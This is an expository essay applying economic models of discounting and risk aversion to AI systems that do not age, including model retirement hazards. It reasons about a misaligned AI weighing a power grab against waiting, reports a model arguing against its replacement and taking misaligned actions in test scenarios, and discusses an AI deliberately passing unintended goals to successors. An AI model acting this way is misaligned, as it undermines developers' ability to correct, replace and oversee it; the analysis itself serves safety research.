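# Patience and risk attitudes of AI systems that do not age or die

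## What do patience and risk attitude mean for an agent?

Patience and risk attitude are two traits that economists use to describe how an agent, such as a person, a company or an AI system, makes choices. Patience describes how much less the agent values a benefit because it comes later, and risk attitude describes how much the agent would give up to swap an uncertain payoff for a certain one. Economists developed both ideas for people, who grow old and die, and mortality is one common explanation of human impatience. AI systems do not age, so they might be more patient than people, or more willing to gamble.

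Patience and risk attitude are most pressing concerns in a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI has three options. It could do its work and accept a small, certain benefit now, such as a payment it may spend as it likes. It could attempt a power grab now, trying to take control of resources or institutions against the will of the people in charge, with a fair chance of failing and losing everything. Or it could stay quiet and wait for better odds. The choice between the payment and the power grab depends mostly on its risk attitude. Whether it acts now or waits depends more on how steeply it discounts later benefits, how likely it is to still be running when a better chance comes, and how far ahead its goals reach (its horizon). But waiting is also risky, because the developers may replace the AI before its odds improve, so risk attitude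 affects that decision too.

### Discounting

An agent's discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down the value of something because it comes later. If the rate is r, a benefit of X that arrives in t years has the present value

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

An agent that discounts at 5% a year values $100 due in ten years at about $61 today. It would take $65 now over the $100 later, but would turn down $55. At 1%, the same $100 is worth about $91 today. Over long periods, a small difference in the rate makes a very large difference in value. At 5%, $100 due in a century is worth 76 cents today, compared with about $37 at 1%.

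An agent can discount later benefits for different reasons. Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that reflects only caring less about later benefits because they are later. An agent with this trait values a later benefit less even if it is certain to receive it and will be no richer by then. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the agent dies, is replaced or otherwise loses its ability to benefit or act. An agent with no pure time preference and a steady hazard of 2% a year has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years (0.98^30), so a benefit that it must be around to enjoy is worth 55% as much to it in thirty years as today. It makes the same choices about such benefits as an agent that is certain to survive but whose pure time preference makes it value a benefit about 2% less for each year of delay. Removing the hazard would make the first agent more patient but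 would not affect the second.

The remaining reason is the expectation of being richer. An extra $100 usually does less for someone who already has a lot, so an agent that expects to have more later will value a later $100 less. Economists combine the reasons in the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who derived the original in 1928. The British government's version is

r = δ + L + μg

where δ is pure time preference, L is an allowance for catastrophic risk, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. With μ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance for appraising public projects, sets δ at 0.5%, L at 1%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives 3.5%. More than half of that rate comes from expected wealth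 and only a seventh from impatience proper. L is a rough counterpart of an individual's hazard rate. It covers disruptions such as natural disasters, together with a small premium because the benefits of projects tend to rise and fall with incomes.

Expected wealth can also lower the rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the ministry commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended assuming growth of 1.5%, a μ of 1.25 and an unchanged δ, then subtracting half a percentage point for rare disasters. Without L, the sum is 1.875%. They argue that a possible deep slump gives people a reason to save, because resources are worth most to those who have become poor. An AI that thought it might later lose most of its resources would have the same reason to save some.

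Hilary Greaves surveys the arguments on both sides of the long-running dispute over whether a society should have any pure time preference, in the context of climate change. For projects that run beyond fifty years, HM Treasury asks officials to repeat the calculation with the rate of pure time preference (δ) set to zero, citing the Stern Review's conclusion that impatience cannot justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. This dispute is about what governments owe to later generations, which is an ethical question, whereas what rate an AI has after training, if any, is a factual one.

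A discount rate also differs from a return on investment. An agent that does not discount the future at all would still rather have $100 now than in ten years if it can invest the money at 5% a year, because it would have about $163 after ten years. So an agent that prefers to get resources early is not necessarily impatient.

The formula for present value describes exponential discounting, in which each further year of delay cuts the value by the same proportion. In hyperbolic discounting, the proportional cut is large at first and then shrinks. A common form is X / (1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. With k at 0.25, an agent prefers $100 today to $120 in a year, because it values the later sum at $96. Offered $100 in ten years or $120 in eleven, the same agent prefers the $120, which it values at $32 against about $29 for the $100. Ten years later it will change its mind and take the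 $100. An exponential discounter at 25% a year takes the $100 in both cases and never reverses its choice. A hyperbolic AI might therefore plan to wait for better odds, then abandon the plan as a smaller prize came within reach. A falling discount rate does not always produce such reversals, though. HM Treasury lowers its discount rate from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75 because the future values of the parameters are uncertain.

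### Risk

Resources are money, computing power, energy and anything else that serves many different goals. A utility function over resources assigns a number to each amount of resources, such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing has an average payoff of $50. A risk-neutral agent values the toss at exactly $50, and its utility function is a straight line. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure $50 to the toss, and its utility function gets flatter as wealth grows, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good, so an agent that is indifferent between the toss and a sure $38 has a certainty equivalent of $38.

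The bend in an agent's utility function describes its preferences between gambles, not how hard it will work. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought that proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, warns against reading motivation into utility functions. Suppose that going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001. This means only that the agent would rather have an even chance of $11 or $1,000 than an even chance of $10 or $1,001. People often work less for an extra dollar once they are rich, but that is because effort is a burden to them.

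Risk-averse agents differ in what wealth does to their caution, and economists mostly work with two families of utility functions. The first is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution. A CARA agent's willingness to take a given bet does not change with its wealth, because extra wealth shrinks the utility differences between all the outcomes by the same factor and leaves their ranking as it was. The second family is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

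u(w) = (w^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(w) when γ = 1

For a CRRA agent it is the willingness to bet a given share of wealth that stays constant. With γ = 1 it accepts a coin toss that would add 50% to its wealth or take away 30%, whether it owns $100 or $100 million. A bet of fixed size becomes a smaller share of its wealth as it grows richer, so it treats that bet more and more as a risk-neutral agent would. The certainty equivalents of the $100 coin toss show the contrast:

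| Wealth before the toss | Risk-neutral | CARA, α = 0.01 | CRRA, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | $38 | $23 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | $41 |
| $1,000 | $50 | $38 | $49 |
| $100,000 | $50 | $38 | just under $50 |

The gap widens when the prize is enormous. CARA utility never rises above 1, so the CARA agent in the table values an even chance of unlimited wealth only as much as a sure gain of about $69. When γ is 1 or less, CRRA utility keeps growing without limit as wealth increases. An agent with γ = 1 and $1,000 values an even chance of rising to $1 billion as highly as having $1 million for certain, and a larger prize would raise that figure further.

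Forethought recommends CARA over CRRA partly because an AI that grew bolder as it grew richer would be a poor safeguard. Another reason is that a CARA agent that refuses a gamble also refuses a bundle of a hundred independent gambles of the same kind, whereas a CRRA agent may refuse each one singly but accept the bundle. Forethought concedes that CARA is a bad model of human preferences but argues that it would be a good target for training.

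How cautious a CARA agent looks depends heavily on the stakes. Forethought calculates that with α at one millionth, the agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is almost risk-neutral at that scale. By the same formula, it values an even chance of unlimited wealth at only about $693,000. Someone who saw this agent make only small bets could easily mistake it for a risk-neutral one.

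Risk attitude also affects patience. In the standard model, the μ of the Ramsey rule and the γ of the CRRA formula are the same number, since both describe how fast extra resources lose value. If utility is linear, μ is zero and expecting to be richer no longer raises the discount rate, so a risk-neutral agent has one less reason to be impatient. The link is partly an artefact of the model. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), writing on climate damages, call it an important critique that the parameter conflates attitudes to risk with attitudes to time. An agent might strongly dislike gambles but not mind whether its consumption varies from year to year. Economists who want to separate the two attitudes use Epstein–Zin preferences, which have a parameter for each.

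### Final goals and resources

An agent values its final goals for their own sake and resources mostly as a means, so its attitudes to risk in the two can differ. The stock example is an AI that wants only paperclips. According to Forethought, for such an AI to be risk-neutral over resources, its utility must be linear in paperclips, so that the millionth counts as much as the first. The AI must also know that resources convert into paperclips at a constant rate, and be rational enough to choose what it believes serves its goal better.

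An AI's attitude to risking resources depends on the rate at which it can convert them into what it values, so that attitude can change even though the goal stays the same. Suppose that the first $1,000 buys cheap wire, enough for 100 paperclips per dollar, and every dollar after that buys only enough for 10. A coin toss for $2,000 or nothing then yields 55,000 paperclips on average, which the AI could also make from a sure $550. It would accept any sure amount above $550 in place of a gamble worth $1,000 on average, although it is risk-neutral about paperclips. Now suppose that it can make no paperclips without a machine that costs $1,500. It would turn down a sure $1,400 for the same coin toss, and an observer would call it reckless with money. An AI for which each further paperclip matters less will be cautious with money even if every dollar buys the same number of paperclips. Its choices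 between sums of money depend on both how many paperclips the money buys and how much it values each further one. Satisficing, which means seeking an outcome that is good enough rather than the best available, is another way for an agent to care less about large amounts.

The same distinction applies to time. HM Treasury discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year but effects on health and life at 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. A benefit thirty years away therefore counts for 36% of its undiscounted value if it is money and 64% if it is health. An AI could likewise discount money heavily while barely discounting its final goal.

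### What could count as the lifespan of an AI

A person has one body and one death, so it is fairly clear what a human hazard rate refers to. An AI model consists of weights, the stored parameters from which all copies run. Each running copy is an instance, which may last only minutes, until its task or conversation ends. The weights last much longer. A company may stop running them when it releases a newer model, but it can keep the files and run them again. A goal may outlast both the instance and the weights if an AI passes it on to successors with different weights.

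Which of these matters depends on what the AI cares about. Forethought describes two extremes in how an instance might value payment. At one, it is indifferent between receiving $5 itself and having $5 go to another instance with the same weights. At the other, it places no value on money that goes to another instance. The first kind of instance loses little by shutting down if other copies keep running, so the hazard rate that matters to it is that of the weights. The second kind stops benefiting when the conversation ends. What an AI cares about also affects how rich it considers itself. An instance with CRRA preferences would make far larger bets if it counted the holdings of a million copies as its own than if it counted only its own account. With CARA preferences, its bets would be the same either way.

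Replacement matters even less to an AI whose only goal is that paperclips get made, no matter by whom. It threatens that goal only if the successor does not share it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance each year of replacing its model, and nine in ten replacements inherit the old model's goal. After ten years, the weights have about a 0.1% chance of still being in use, while the goal has about a 60% chance of having survived. Someone who based the hazard rate on the weights would expect the agent to be extremely impatient, while someone who based it on the goal would expect it to discount the future by about 5% a year.

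An agent's horizon can also be longer or shorter than its lifespan. People plant trees and endow colleges whose benefits they will not live to see, and their own chance of dying is no reason to discount a result that will arrive whether or not they are alive. Similarly, an AI instance with an hour left could give up something now for an outcome in the next century if its goals reached that far. An AI whose weights a company stored forever would have no use for the time if it cared only about finishing its current task.

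## How much of human impatience comes from ageing and death?

Someone who might die before a benefit arrives has a reason to prefer a smaller benefit now. Economists' standard way of including that risk comes from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. He weighted the utility of consumption at each future date by the chance of being alive on that date:

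expected lifetime utility = ∫ s(t) D(t) u(c(t)) dt

Here s(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, D(t) is the weight that pure time preference puts on time t, and u(c(t)) is the utility of consumption at that time. Suppose a person has a 98% chance of surviving the next year, and would value next year's utility 3% less than this year's even if survival were certain. Next year's utility then counts for 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of this year's. The two reasons for discounting add up, so for someone whose consumption stays level

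r = δ + h

where δ is again pure time preference and h is the hazard rate of death. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, credit Yaari with giving a rigorous basis to Irving Fisher's older claim that an uncertain lifetime makes people less patient. Economists still use the sum. In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), a model of work and saving, an agent whose most likely age of death is 60 works less and spends more than one whose most likely age of death is 80.

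The sum applies only to benefits that a person must be alive to enjoy, and even for these, insurance can cancel the effect of mortality on spending. A fair annuity pays an income for life, and the money of buyers who die goes to those who survive. For someone with a 1.4% yearly risk of death, it returns about 1.4 percentage points more per year than ordinary savings, which offsets the extra discounting caused by that risk. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, notes that in the standard model with perfect annuity markets, mortality does not affect how fast a person's spending grows or shrinks over a lifetime.

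### Mortality rates and measured discount rates

Mortality in rich countries is very low until late in life. Huang and colleagues use a formula, based loosely on Americans who buy annuities, in which the risk of death doubles about every six and a half years of age. The table compares the formula's results with two discount rates cited in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). A meta-analysis of experiments with adults, by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, found an average of about 33% a year, while economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%.

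| Age | Hazard rate of death | Share of a 5% discount rate | Share of a 33% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02% | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 28% | 4% |

The formula gives figures that are too low for young adults in general. Bommier puts American mortality at about 0.2% at age 40 and below 1% until 60. Even 0.2% is only a twenty-fifth of the lower discount rate.

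At a discount rate of 33% a year, $100 due in a year is worth about $75 today. The risk of death alone would justify that rate only for someone with a 25% chance of dying within the year, which the formula puts at about age 98.

People may have inherited an impatience that suited their ancestors, who died at higher rates than people do today. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) cite estimates, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that put yearly mortality during human evolution at 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds. They compare these figures with measured discount rates as high as 12 to 20%. Ancestral mortality would therefore still leave most of the impatience unexplained.

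Some of the remainder has causes other than pure time preference. A subject may doubt that the experimenter will pay, may need the cash now, or may expect to be richer next year. According to Growiec and Prettner, the meta-analysis also found that estimates vary enormously with context, and that people are less patient about health than about money.

### Risk aversion over the length of life

Mortality could cause more impatience than Yaari's sum allows. Bommier (2006) pointed out in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* that the usual model assumes people are risk-neutral over the length of their lives. In that model, a person with no pure time preference and a constant quality of life would be indifferent between 40 more years for certain and an even chance of 80 more years or immediate death, whereas many people would surely take the certain 40 years.

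Bommier therefore proposed a model with no pure time preference at all, in which people are risk-averse over their total lifetime utility:

U = φ(∫ u(c(t)) dt)

The function φ gets flatter as lifetime utility grows, like the utility function of someone who is risk-averse over money. For a person with this φ, the worst outcome is a life that is both short and frugal. Spending early guards against it, because someone who then dies young will at least have lived well. In this model people are impatient only because they might die, but their discount rate can be far higher than their mortality rate.

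Bommier proved that if everyone faces the same mortality, his model can match the behaviour of anyone in Yaari's model whose pure time preference is zero or positive. But the two models give different results when mortality changes. He set both so that a 30-year-old American in 1937 discounted the future at 4% a year, then put in the mortality rates of later years. By 1960 the discount rate had fallen to 3.75% in Yaari's model, and to between 2.1% and 2.3% in two versions of his own. After 1960, the rate in his model rose a little, because mortality at age 30 fell only slightly while life expectancy kept rising, and someone with more years ahead loses more by dying now and so has more reason to spend early.

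Two American studies that Bommier cites fit this account. They found that poorer and less educated people have higher discount rates, and that these differences are much larger than the differences in mortality. Bommier's model predicts this pattern, whereas Yaari's does so only if these groups also differ in pure time preference. That is plausible, since poverty or schooling might affect patience directly.

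### Evidence from people with different life expectancies

Economists relied on mortality to explain impatience for decades before they had much evidence for the link. In 2009, Chao, Szrek and colleagues noted in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* that few studies had tested it. In the largest test so far, *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, Sunde, Falk and Hermle combined a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries with United Nations life tables. Respondents made five choices between 100 euros today and a varying sum in twelve months, and said how willing they were to give something up now to benefit more later. The life tables gave the average number of years left to people of each age and sex in each country.

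Older people have fewer years left, so simply comparing the patience of young and old people would confuse the effects of age with those of life expectancy. Sunde and colleagues separated the two by comparing age groups across countries. The difference in remaining years between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds, for instance, differs between South Africa and the United States, so they could check whether the difference in patience varied with it. Ten more years of remaining life was associated with an increase in patience of 16.3% of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. People with more years left were also more likely to have saved money in the past year.

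Patience fell steadily with age before adjustment for life expectancy, but after adjustment it rose until about 60 and then levelled off or declined slightly. So older people's greater impatience in the raw data may come from having less time left rather than from age itself. Sunde and colleagues found no significant association between life expectancy and willingness to take risks.

These results are correlations. A person's own patience can hardly have affected the life tables, because they record the deaths of older people, but groups that live longer may differ in other ways that affect patience. Patient people may also live longer because they look after their health. Among people with very few years left, those with the least time were slightly more patient, and a simulation in which patient people survive longer produced a similar pattern. The survey measure also cannot show how many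 percentage points of anyone's discount rate come from mortality.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied a much larger difference in life expectancy, using people who learn that they carry the mutation for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that shortens life. Sunde and colleagues cite this work among studies that link health to forward-looking choices, such as whether to invest in education or save for retirement. Life expectancy can affect these choices even if pure time preference stays the same. Someone who expects to fall ill at 45 has less reason to study for a degree than someone who expects to work until 65, because they have fewer years to benefit from it.

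### Evolutionary explanations

Natural selection might have favoured impatience for reasons other than each individual's risk of death, and one proposed reason is sexual reproduction. A mother who saves resources for her daughter benefits someone who carries only half of her genes. If the population is stable and the daughter will use the resources one generation later, they must do the daughter twice as much good as they would have done the mother to help pass on the mother's genes equally well. Rogers concluded from this argument in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that the long-term real interest rate should be ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. He also predicted that young adults would discount the future more steeply than their elders.

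Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accepted the paper's basic insight but rejected its figure of 2%. They argued that its utility function does not produce behaviour that would be stable under natural selection. The paper's result also depends on parents making a certain kind of transfer to their children, which they need not do in general.

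If Rogers were right, this source of impatience would disappear for an organism that reproduces asexually. Its offspring carry all its genes, so in a stable population ln(2) becomes ln(1), which is zero. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* contains a related result for a one-sex population. If resources pass efficiently between generations, the interest rate equals the population growth rate, which is also zero in a stable population.

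Growiec and Prettner bring individual death, reproduction and extinction into one model. Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies, M the chance that humanity goes extinct, and b the birth rate. The weight on each further year depends on whose benefits count:

| What the agent values | Weight on each further year | Weight if births exactly replace deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own consumption | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
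| The consumption of its whole dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| The survival of its genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) |

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for the genetic material lost when a child inherits only part of each parent's genome. If m is 1.5%, M is 0.1%, α is one half and births replace deaths, a selfish individual discounts at about 1.6% a year. Someone who cares equally about every member of the dynasty discounts at 0.1%, and the rate for the genes is about 0.85%. Reproduction hedges the risk of individual death because descendants can enjoy what their ancestors do not live to use. With exact copying, α would be 1 and the hedge would be complete.

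Having more descendants does not hedge against extinction, because extinction would kill them all at once. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for projects that would prevent it. They allow an exception if people are convinced that a particular project will reduce the risk. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and Growiec and Prettner do not test whether people who fear extinction save less.

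Robson and Samuelson consider disasters that kill many people at once without causing extinction. They begin with a population in which deaths are independent. An individual that delays having offspring may die first, and the rest of the population grows while it waits. Natural selection therefore favours a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality. If mortality falls equally at all ages, the population grows faster by the same amount, so the discount rate does not change.

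Shared disasters raise the discount rate above the sum of long-run population growth and average mortality. Suppose that in ordinary years a population grows by 2% and 2% of its members die, but about once in 35 years a famine kills half of those who would otherwise have survived. The population does not grow in the long run and average mortality is about 3.4%, so the sum is also about 3.4%. Natural selection still favours a discount rate of 4%, the sum of growth and mortality in ordinary years, because the famines halve the number of early and late breeders alike and so give late breeders no advantage.

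Robson and Samuelson suggest that severe shared risks could explain why people discount so much more than mortality and population growth would justify. But because mortality and growth offset each other in their model, the discount rate can be no higher than the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. If women had five daughters each, at an average age of 28, that growth rate would be less than 6% a year. Shared risks might therefore explain a discount rate of 5%, but not one of 12% or more.

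This model assumes that parents pass on their traits intact, so it applies directly to organisms that clone themselves. A population of clones that could double every year would evolve a discount rate of 69% a year, even if its members never aged. When reproduction is this fast, a delay leaves far fewer descendants, because each copy made early can make further copies.

Sozou (1998) offered an explanation for hyperbolic discounting that depends on neither ageing nor reproduction. An animal that waits to eat may lose its food to a rival, and it may not know how likely this is. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the chance that the food is still there after time t is

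1 / (1 + kt)

This is the common form of hyperbolic discounting. With k at 0.25 a year, the chance of losing the food is 20% in the first year, but only about 7% in the eleventh year if it has lasted that long. Food that has survived ten years is probably in a safe place. An ageless animal, or a clone, would have the same reason to discount this way.

Sozou's argument does not by itself imply that an animal will abandon its plans. An animal that has watched the same food for ten years should have learned that the risk of losing it is low, and should keep waiting. It would reverse its plans if it treated every new opportunity as equally uncertain, or followed a fixed rule without learning. Robson and Samuelson object that a risk that food will disappear belongs in an agent's beliefs about what it can obtain, and that economists should not assume evolution has built such risks into its preferences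 unless they need to. They also object that Sozou assumes evolution favours the greatest total consumption, whereas they derive what it favours from population growth.

### Noisy forecasts

People might also look impatient because they find the future hard to picture. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson model agents that are perfectly patient but can only estimate how much they will value later events, with estimates that are right on average but contain random error. A sensible agent moves each estimate towards what it would have expected without one, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the estimate is 1 / (1 + kt), where k is larger for worse forecasters.

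Suppose k is 0.1 a year and the agent expects events to be worth nothing to it by default. If it estimates that a holiday in ten years will be worth 100 units of utility, it acts as though the holiday were worth 50. An agent with perfect foresight would use the full 100. An observer would conclude that the first agent discounts hyperbolically, although it cares about later utility exactly as much as utility now. It may change its mind as an event approaches and its estimate improves, but it does not want to commit itself in advance, because its problem is poor foresight rather than weak self-control.

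The model predicts that people will discount less if they are better at forecasting, have more experience with the kind of choice they face, or have more time to think. It also predicts that older people will discount less unless their cognitive abilities have declined. This is consistent with the rise in patience up to about age 60 that Sunde and colleagues found after adjusting for life expectancy, though experience could also make people more patient in other ways. It is less clear how much noise matters in experiments that state the exact sums and dates, because the uncertainty there would have to be about how useful the money will be when it arrives.

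### If ageing stopped

Suppose a treatment held everyone's mortality at the level of a 30-year-old. In Yaari's model, a 30-year-old's discount rate for the coming year would not change. Benefits in the distant future would be worth more to them, because their chance of living to 90 would rise from about 34% to 99% under the formula Huang and colleagues use. With a pure time preference of 4% a year, a benefit at 90 would be worth about 9% of the same benefit today, up from 3%. A 70-year-old with the same pure time preference would discount the coming year at about 4%, down from 5.4%.

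Most other reasons for discounting would remain. People who expected to become richer would still value a later dollar less. People already alive would keep whatever impatience they inherited, and in Robson and Samuelson's model, lower mortality would not favour more patient descendants. Forecasts of the distant future would still be noisy, although people with centuries of experience might get better at making them.

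In Bommier's model, stopping ageing could make people less patient. Suppose a person has constant absolute risk aversion over the length of life, and finds 20 more years for certain about as good as an even chance of 80 years or immediate death. With the mortality rates in the table and a constant quality of life, Bommier's formula gives this person a discount rate of only about 0.1% at age 30. If mortality stayed at 0.02% a year from then on, life expectancy would be almost 5,000 years and the discount rate would rise to about 3%. The risk of dying that year would be the same, but an early death would take away thousands of years instead of decades, so the person would have much more reason to enjoy things now. The rate would fall to zero only if accidents and every other cause of death were also eliminated.

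## Would an AI that does not age be more patient?

Ageing accounts for little of human impatience, so an AI that was like a person except that it did not age would be only slightly more patient. The case for AIs being patient therefore also relies on other differences between software and people.

Software does not wear out, and its operator can move it to a new machine when the old one fails. An AI can still end if someone deletes it or cuts off its power, but its yearly risk of ending need not rise with age as a person's does. Natural selection has not made it impatient, though it may have learned impatience from people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against expecting human drives in an artificial mind, whose only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely. That goal gives the AI no reason to prefer a digit this year to one next year.

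Exact copying can reduce the hazard further. Suppose a data centre has a 10% chance each year of losing the weights it stores. If three data centres hold copies and fail independently, the chance of losing all three in a year is 0.1%, and the operator can replace any single copy that is lost. An AI that did not mind which copy survived would have almost no reason to discount the future. But copying does not protect against a developer withdrawing every copy at once.

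An agent whose goals concern the future usually has a reason to survive, because it can help achieve them if it is still running. It also has a reason to keep the same goals, since a future self with different goals would work on something else. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals more basic than surviving, especially for software that can copy itself or switch hardware. Such an AI could lose any particular machine, or even its memories, without much harm to its plans if its goals carried on elsewhere.

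Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change unless their designers prevented it. In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then works against everything it used to value. He allowed three exceptions: an AI might have an odd goal that refers to its own goals, delete part of a goal to save storage, or acquire a taste for revenge and let its rivals see this to deter them. Bostrom adds that an AI might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. An AI that wanted partners for long-term deals might likewise make itself more patient.

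These arguments explain why a patient AI would stay patient, but not why it would be patient in the first place. Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to survive assumes an agent that already has goals for the future. An AI that discounted the future at a steady 50% a year would have the same reason to keep its discount rate as a patient AI would. If it became more patient, it would give up early benefits for later ones on terms that it now considers bad.

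A hyperbolic discounter has more reason to change, because its future self will be less willing to wait than it would now like. If it could edit its own preferences, it would make its future selves keep its present view of each later delay. With a steepness k of 0.25, a year's delay would then reduce a benefit's value by about 7% in year ten and under 2% in year 50, instead of 20% each time, so its later selves would be more and more patient. Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit, if doing so takes few enough resources. This would remove a hyperbolic discounter's preference reversals but would not change a steady discount rate, however steep.

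Some evidence suggests that existing models object to losing their goals. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes fictional scenarios in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values, and it took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. Bostrom's account would predict this behavior. But language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines resisting shutdown, and the model may have been imitating those stories. Objecting to replacement also does not show how steeply a model discounts later benefits.

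### Competition and long views

Competition might produce patience even if no designer intended it. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Robin Hanson describes history as a contest between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. But almost all their behaviour has served the short term, which he attributes to the difficulty of planning far ahead. He expects that competitors that care about the distant future and can plan for it will eventually appear, and that this advantage will make them dominant.

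Hanson's competitors include companies, cities and families, and he does not claim that a long life gives them a long view. He doubts that longer human lifespans would help much, because "even immortals can prioritize the short run". One of his proposals is to free some organisations from tight human control and let selection favour those with better long-term judgement. He admits that he hesitates to create powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of living people.

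The argument includes no timeline, and it applies to AIs only if they compete for long-run success. Developers currently choose which models to copy, and they have strong commercial reasons to choose those that do customers' work well. A model that neglected this year's work to be better placed in ten years would lose its customers long before then. However, customers may increasingly want AIs that can manage projects lasting months or years, which would favor models that plan at least that far ahead.

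In Robson and Samuelson's model, a population of clones that can double every year evolves a very steep discount rate, which seems to point the other way. The conflict is partly a matter of wording. An agent that cared only about its share of the distant future would also hurry to make copies, because early copies can make further copies. It would want resources soon, but it would be willing to give up almost any immediate enjoyment to invest them.

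### Replacement and retraining

An AI that does not age may still have a short working life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* list the dates when each company stops offering models to software developers. Both companies put a date in the technical names of many models, which roughly indicates when each one entered service.

| Model | Date in its name | Scheduled end of service | Months |
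|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired eleven models with dated names, after an average of about 16 months. A steady 50% chance of replacement each year would give a similar average, about 17 months. If a model with that hazard values only what it will be there to do, a benefit a year away is worth half as much to it as the same benefit now. A benefit ten years away is worth about a thousandth. With no pure time preference, its discount rate is the h that solves

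e^(−h) = 0.5, so h = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

This is 69% a year if discounting is continuous, as in the sum r = δ + h. The same halving is a rate of 100% in the formula X / (1 + r)^t, which compounds once a year. The risk of death adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate of a 40-year-old American. The model would also be more impatient than the average adult in experiments.

The same hazard matters much less over short periods. A 50% chance of replacement in a year works out to about 1.3% in a week, so a model doing a week-long task would have little reason to hurry because of it.

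In practice, models are not retired at a steady rate. Anthropic lists its newest models as retiring no sooner than a year after release. All eleven retired models served for at least a year, nine of them for between 12 and 17 months, and the longest-serving lasted 25 months. On that record, a new model that valued only its own work would hardly discount benefits in the coming year. It would give a benefit 18 months away about 18% of its full value, and a benefit three years away no value. Its risk of retirement rises with time in service, much as human mortality rises with age, although the model does not deteriorate.

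Developers could make these working lives longer or shorter. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Models might therefore last longer if running them became cheaper or if new ones came out less often. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring models on general release, but warns that it may give as little as two weeks for previews.

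Retraining is a different hazard because it can change a model's goals without ending its service. An AI that cared only about staying in use might welcome it, since a better model may last longer, but for an AI that cared about its present goals, retraining that changed them could be as bad as deletion. If an AI has a 50% chance of replacement each year and, independently, a 20% chance that retraining will change its goals, the chance that it is still in service with the same goals after a year is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If nothing else can pursue those goals, the equivalent discount rate is about 92%.

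The result changes again if replacements may share the goal. Suppose that there is no retraining, that the yearly chance of replacement is still 50%, and that the AI cares only whether the model in service has its goal:

| Chance that a replacement shares the goal | Yearly chance of losing the goal | Equivalent discount rate | Value of a benefit ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 69% | 0.1% |
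| 50% | 25% | 29% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 95% |

A misaligned AI may be nearer the top of this table than an aligned one. Developers try to pass on the goals they intended and remove the ones they didn't, so an AI with unintended goals should expect its successors to have different goals if the developer has noticed the problem. If nobody has noticed, similar data and training methods might reproduce the same unintended goal in later models. The AI might also help train its successor, which would give it a chance to pass the goal on deliberately.

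### Preserving the weights

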